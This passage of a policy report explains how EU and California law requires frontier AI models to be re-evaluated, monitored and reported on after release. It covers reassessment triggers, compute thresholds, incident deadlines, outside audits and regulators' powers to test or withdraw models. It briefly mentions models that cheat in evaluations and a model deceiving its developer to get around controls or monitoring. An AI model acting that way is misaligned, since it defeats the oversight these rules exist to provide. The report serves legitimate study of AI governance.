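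Automation saves the most on repeated tests of a known danger. It saves much less on identifying a new threat, timing human experts or questioning a company's staff. Evaluators who automate the screening of old models can keep more of their scarce specialists for these tasks.

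## Laws and commitments that require evaluation after release

Laws can require developers to keep testing a model after release, set deadlines for reporting harm, and let officials test the model themselves. The European Union's rules for the most advanced models do all three, while California relies mainly on developers to publish and report.

### Which models and systems the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work, and high-risk systems, which have a sensitive purpose such as choosing between job applicants. If a recruitment company builds a hiring product on a general-purpose model, such as the coding model, the company is responsible for the product and the developer is responsible for the model.

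The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the EU AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyber attacks.

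The Act leaves the details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can follow the code to show that they comply, though doing so is not conclusive proof. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, those that don't follow it have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The duties began to apply in August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models but has to wait until 2027 for existing ones.

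California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first US state law aimed at the most advanced models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### A duty to reassess after a change

A developer that follows the EU code carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the process. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

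After release, the developer continues with lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and explains in advance. The code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, inference compute or the tools a model can use. A worrying result should lead to a broader assessment or a new full one.

The developer also has to repeat the full assessment and update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its original justification. The code gives five examples:

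- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed, for example through more training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model differently or have built it into new systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong.

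This list covers most of the ways a released model can become more dangerous, including some that do not change its weights. The developer does not have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid.

The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the developer makes a material change itself, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For anything else, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The coding model's developer would have had to assess the browser before May, but would have no fixed deadline for assessing a scaffold that an outsider published in August.

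If the developer finds that the risk is no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections and reassess the model. The condition for release therefore applies for as long as the model is on the market. The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" weakens this requirement, because a developer that looks for problems carelessly will find fewer grounds. The required lighter tests and monitoring reduce this weakness, but the developer designs those too.

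CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's minimum standard far above current industry practice and expects it to improve safety if enough developers adopt it.

California's duty is narrower. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Because the developer's own decision to release a model triggers the transparency report, events outside the company do not require a new one.

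| Event in the coding model's first year | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release in March | Full assessment and Model Report | Transparency report |
| Browser in May | New assessment before launch, if the browser materially changes what the model can do | New report only if this is a "substantially modified version" |
| New checkpoint in July | New assessment before launch, if the change is material | New report only if this is a "substantially modified version" |
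| Outsider's scaffold in August | New assessment within a reasonable time, if the scaffold undermines the case for safety | No new report |
| Six months after release, in September | Updated Model Report, if the model is still among the developer's most capable | No matching duty |

### When an updated model counts as a new one

Lawmakers need some way to tell a routine update from a change that requires new evidence. With the wrong threshold, developers might have to reassess a model after every minor fix, or they could change it drastically without another assessment.

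Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's further work on a model it has pre-trained never creates a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that such work, including fine-tuning, belongs to the same model's lifecycle whether it happens before or after release. The July checkpoint would legally be the same model as the one released in March. The developer may still have to test it, because the code requires reassessment when a change is material. The code also treats versions with different tools as versions of one model, so adding the browser can trigger a reassessment even though the weights stay the same.

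Whether an updated model counts as new or existing could still affect when enforcement begins. Until 2027, the AI Office cannot act on models that were on the market before August 2025. A developer could keep improving such a model and argue that it remains an existing one, though this argument would be much harder to make after a new pre-training run.

#### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Those duties cover only the modification. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute should use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

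Suppose that the coding model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. A customer would become a provider only after using more than

(1/3) × 3 × 10^25 = 10^25 operations

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. One per cent would be 3 × 10^23 operations, about 3 per cent of the threshold. A customer could therefore fine-tune the coding model to attack computer networks and stay far below the threshold.

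The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends this approach on the grounds that it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Compute is also easier to check than danger, but a compute threshold misses tools, scaffolds and low-compute fine-tuning. The code partly makes up for this by requiring the original developer to choose protections that withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how it releases the model, and to leave a safety margin for later improvements.

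#### Leaving the definition to developers

SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The law sets no numerical threshold for such a "substantial modification", so developers can adapt the definition as technology changes, and outsiders can check whether a company follows its own rule. But a developer can choose a lenient rule, such as counting only new weights, and then give a model access to a web browser without publishing a new report.

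A definition based on measured capability would be closer to what matters, but it would be circular, because the developer would have to test an update to find out whether it needs testing. The EU code addresses this by having developers run light tests first, then a full assessment if the results show it is needed.

The code also exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from some duties. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant light benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause serious harm. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the code's publication. But the code does not require developers to keep using the same reference model, so a series of minor increases could add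 up.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to medical devices that contain AI in advance. A manufacturer normally has to go back to the FDA before making a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the intended changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

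Suppose a program marks possible tumours on lung scans, and its manufacturer plans to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. The plan might allow each new version only if it finds at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a reserved set of scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The FDA can judge this rule before anyone trains the new version.

The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a second assessment.

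These arrangements suit products with a defined purpose and a known right answer. The scan program only looks for tumours, and doctors can establish whether a patient had one. The coding model has no fixed list of uses, and a change that makes it better at repairing software may also make it better at breaking into it. Its developer cannot set a pass mark for an ability that nobody has foreseen. Outsiders can also change what the model can do by writing a scaffold, and they are not bound by the developer's plan.

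A plan could still work for limited changes. A regulator might agree in advance to updates that fix known faults, as long as they add no tools and each new version completes no more than 3 of the 20 simulated attacks. The EU code has a weaker version of this idea. Each Model Report must describe in general terms how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months. The AI Office receives that description but does not have to approve it.

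### Periodic reports

The EU code requires developers to update the Model Report at least every six months for each of their most capable models on the market. Each update must be based on a new full assessment, though developers can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

The code lets a developer skip an update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The first exception could be too generous when a model's weights and tools stay the same but outsiders learn to get better performance from it. The developer would still have a separate duty to respond to new developments, but without a fixed date.

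The reports contain enough detail for a regulator to question a developer's conclusions. For each relevant evaluation, the developer has to explain the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples can reveal a badly designed test but will seldom reveal rare cheating. If a model cheats in 5 per cent of runs, the chance that all five samples look clean is

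0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

The AI Office can ask for more samples, which would help. It also receives a list of what has changed since the last report.

The developer must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

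The developer also has to review its whole safety framework at least every 12 months, checking whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it. It has to record any breaches and, if more might occur, draw up a plan to prevent them. Outside evaluators can seldom check whether a developer follows its own rules, so a written record would be useful to the AI Office, even though the developer writes it.

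Developers of less advanced general-purpose models have a lighter duty. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date and give it to the authorities on request. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a large developer has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This covers models that the public may never see, which METR wants to receive more attention. But a duty to summarize "any assessment" does not require a new test each quarter, and officials who receive only a summary have little to check it against. How much testing the developer does before writing the summary depends on its published framework, which it has to follow.

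### Monitoring and incident reports

The EU code requires developers to monitor their models from release to retirement. They can choose among methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware. A developer that runs its own products, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model inside them.

The European Commission's *Article 72* separately requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The recruitment company would therefore have to monitor how its product treats applicants, however well the developer of the underlying model monitors cyber attacks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, providers need such monitoring to correct problems in time and to deal with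 risks from systems that continue to learn.

This rule will take longer to have an effect because the high-risk duties have a new timetable. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's guide, lists the timetable among the main changes in a 2026 package of amendments. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans, so the first providers may have only three months to use them before their duties start.

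#### Deadlines

When monitoring or a complaint reveals serious harm, the EU code gives developers between 2 and 15 days to send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
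| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement. Suppose the coding model permanently disables part of an electricity company's control system on 1 June, but the company does not trace the cause and tell the developer until 20 June. The report is due by 22 June, three weeks after the damage. A developer that reasonably suspects its model caused the harm must also report it, even without proof.

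The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The developer must keep the records for at least five years.

Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. If the coding model issued a command that would have disabled the control system but the command timed out, the developer might not have to file an incident report. It would still have to consider whether the near miss undermined its safety case and, if so, reassess the model.

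California's reporting deadlines are 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. But SB 53 counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, while the EU code can require a report within five days even if nobody is hurt. Thieves can keep copies of the weights indefinitely, so an early report gives officials and possible victims time to act before anyone is injured.

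California's definition is broader in another respect because it includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might have to report such deception even if the model had never left the company and had caused no injury.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a model is used with other people's software. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". If criminals used the coding model with the August scaffold, the model's developer might argue that the scaffold was mainly responsible. Running the scaffold with several models could help show how much the coding model contributed.

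Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that state officials may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but that the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027. Secrecy protects details that attackers could use and may encourage companies to report more fully, but it also prevents customers from learning which developer had the most incidents.

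### Outside audits

The EU code requires developers to open their models to outside testing, though it does not require a yearly audit of every released model. As part of monitoring, a developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt.

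Evaluators must be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing them and may not train its models on their test runs without permission. These terms would address several complaints about voluntary access, but the developer still handles the applications and decides, at least at first, how many evaluators are enough.

The code also contains a safe harbour for these evaluators. The developer may not take legal or technical action against them over their tests or publications, provided that they follow its published disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. The procedure can give the developer time to fix a flaw by delaying publication, but for no more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer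 delay is exceptionally necessary.

SB 53 requires less. A large developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the protections against them. Readers can therefore learn whether a company plans to use outside evaluators, but the law does not order an audit, set a level of access, or give evaluators a right to demand access.

### A regulator's power to test or restrict a model

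The AI Office can begin by requesting documents and information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the office cannot judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how its developer trained it.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office test a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

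The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, gives the Commission much deeper access for these tests than most outside evaluators have had. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's own staff can use. It can set a minimum connection speed so that a developer could not slow an evaluation with a tight usage cap. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the tests, which would stop the company from learning the questions and preparing its next model for them.

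Finding experts may be harder than getting access. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and many experienced evaluators have worked with the leading companies. The regulation does not ban everyone with such ties, so the Commission can choose between a more experienced expert and a more independent one.

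Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission act on the results of an evaluation. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to take protective measures. Where necessary, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. A developer that refuses access or ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

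The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act. The Commission can even keep a model off the market. Before it imposes a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them, apart from confidential material. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

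These procedures would have answered some of the objections to the unexplained US order against Claude Fable 5. In the EU, a request for access to a model must state its legal basis and reasons. But an interim order could come quickly and on incomplete evidence, so a developer might still have to withdraw a product before having a full chance to reply.

SB 53 gives California no comparable power to test a model or order its withdrawal. The state Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold for large developers, and far less for the biggest companies. The law's main sanction may therefore be publicity, since customers, journalists and courts can hold a developer to the framework it has published.

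For an open model, the most effective of these legal powers is the power to keep it off the market before its developer publishes the weights, because a recall would not reach copies people had already downloaded.
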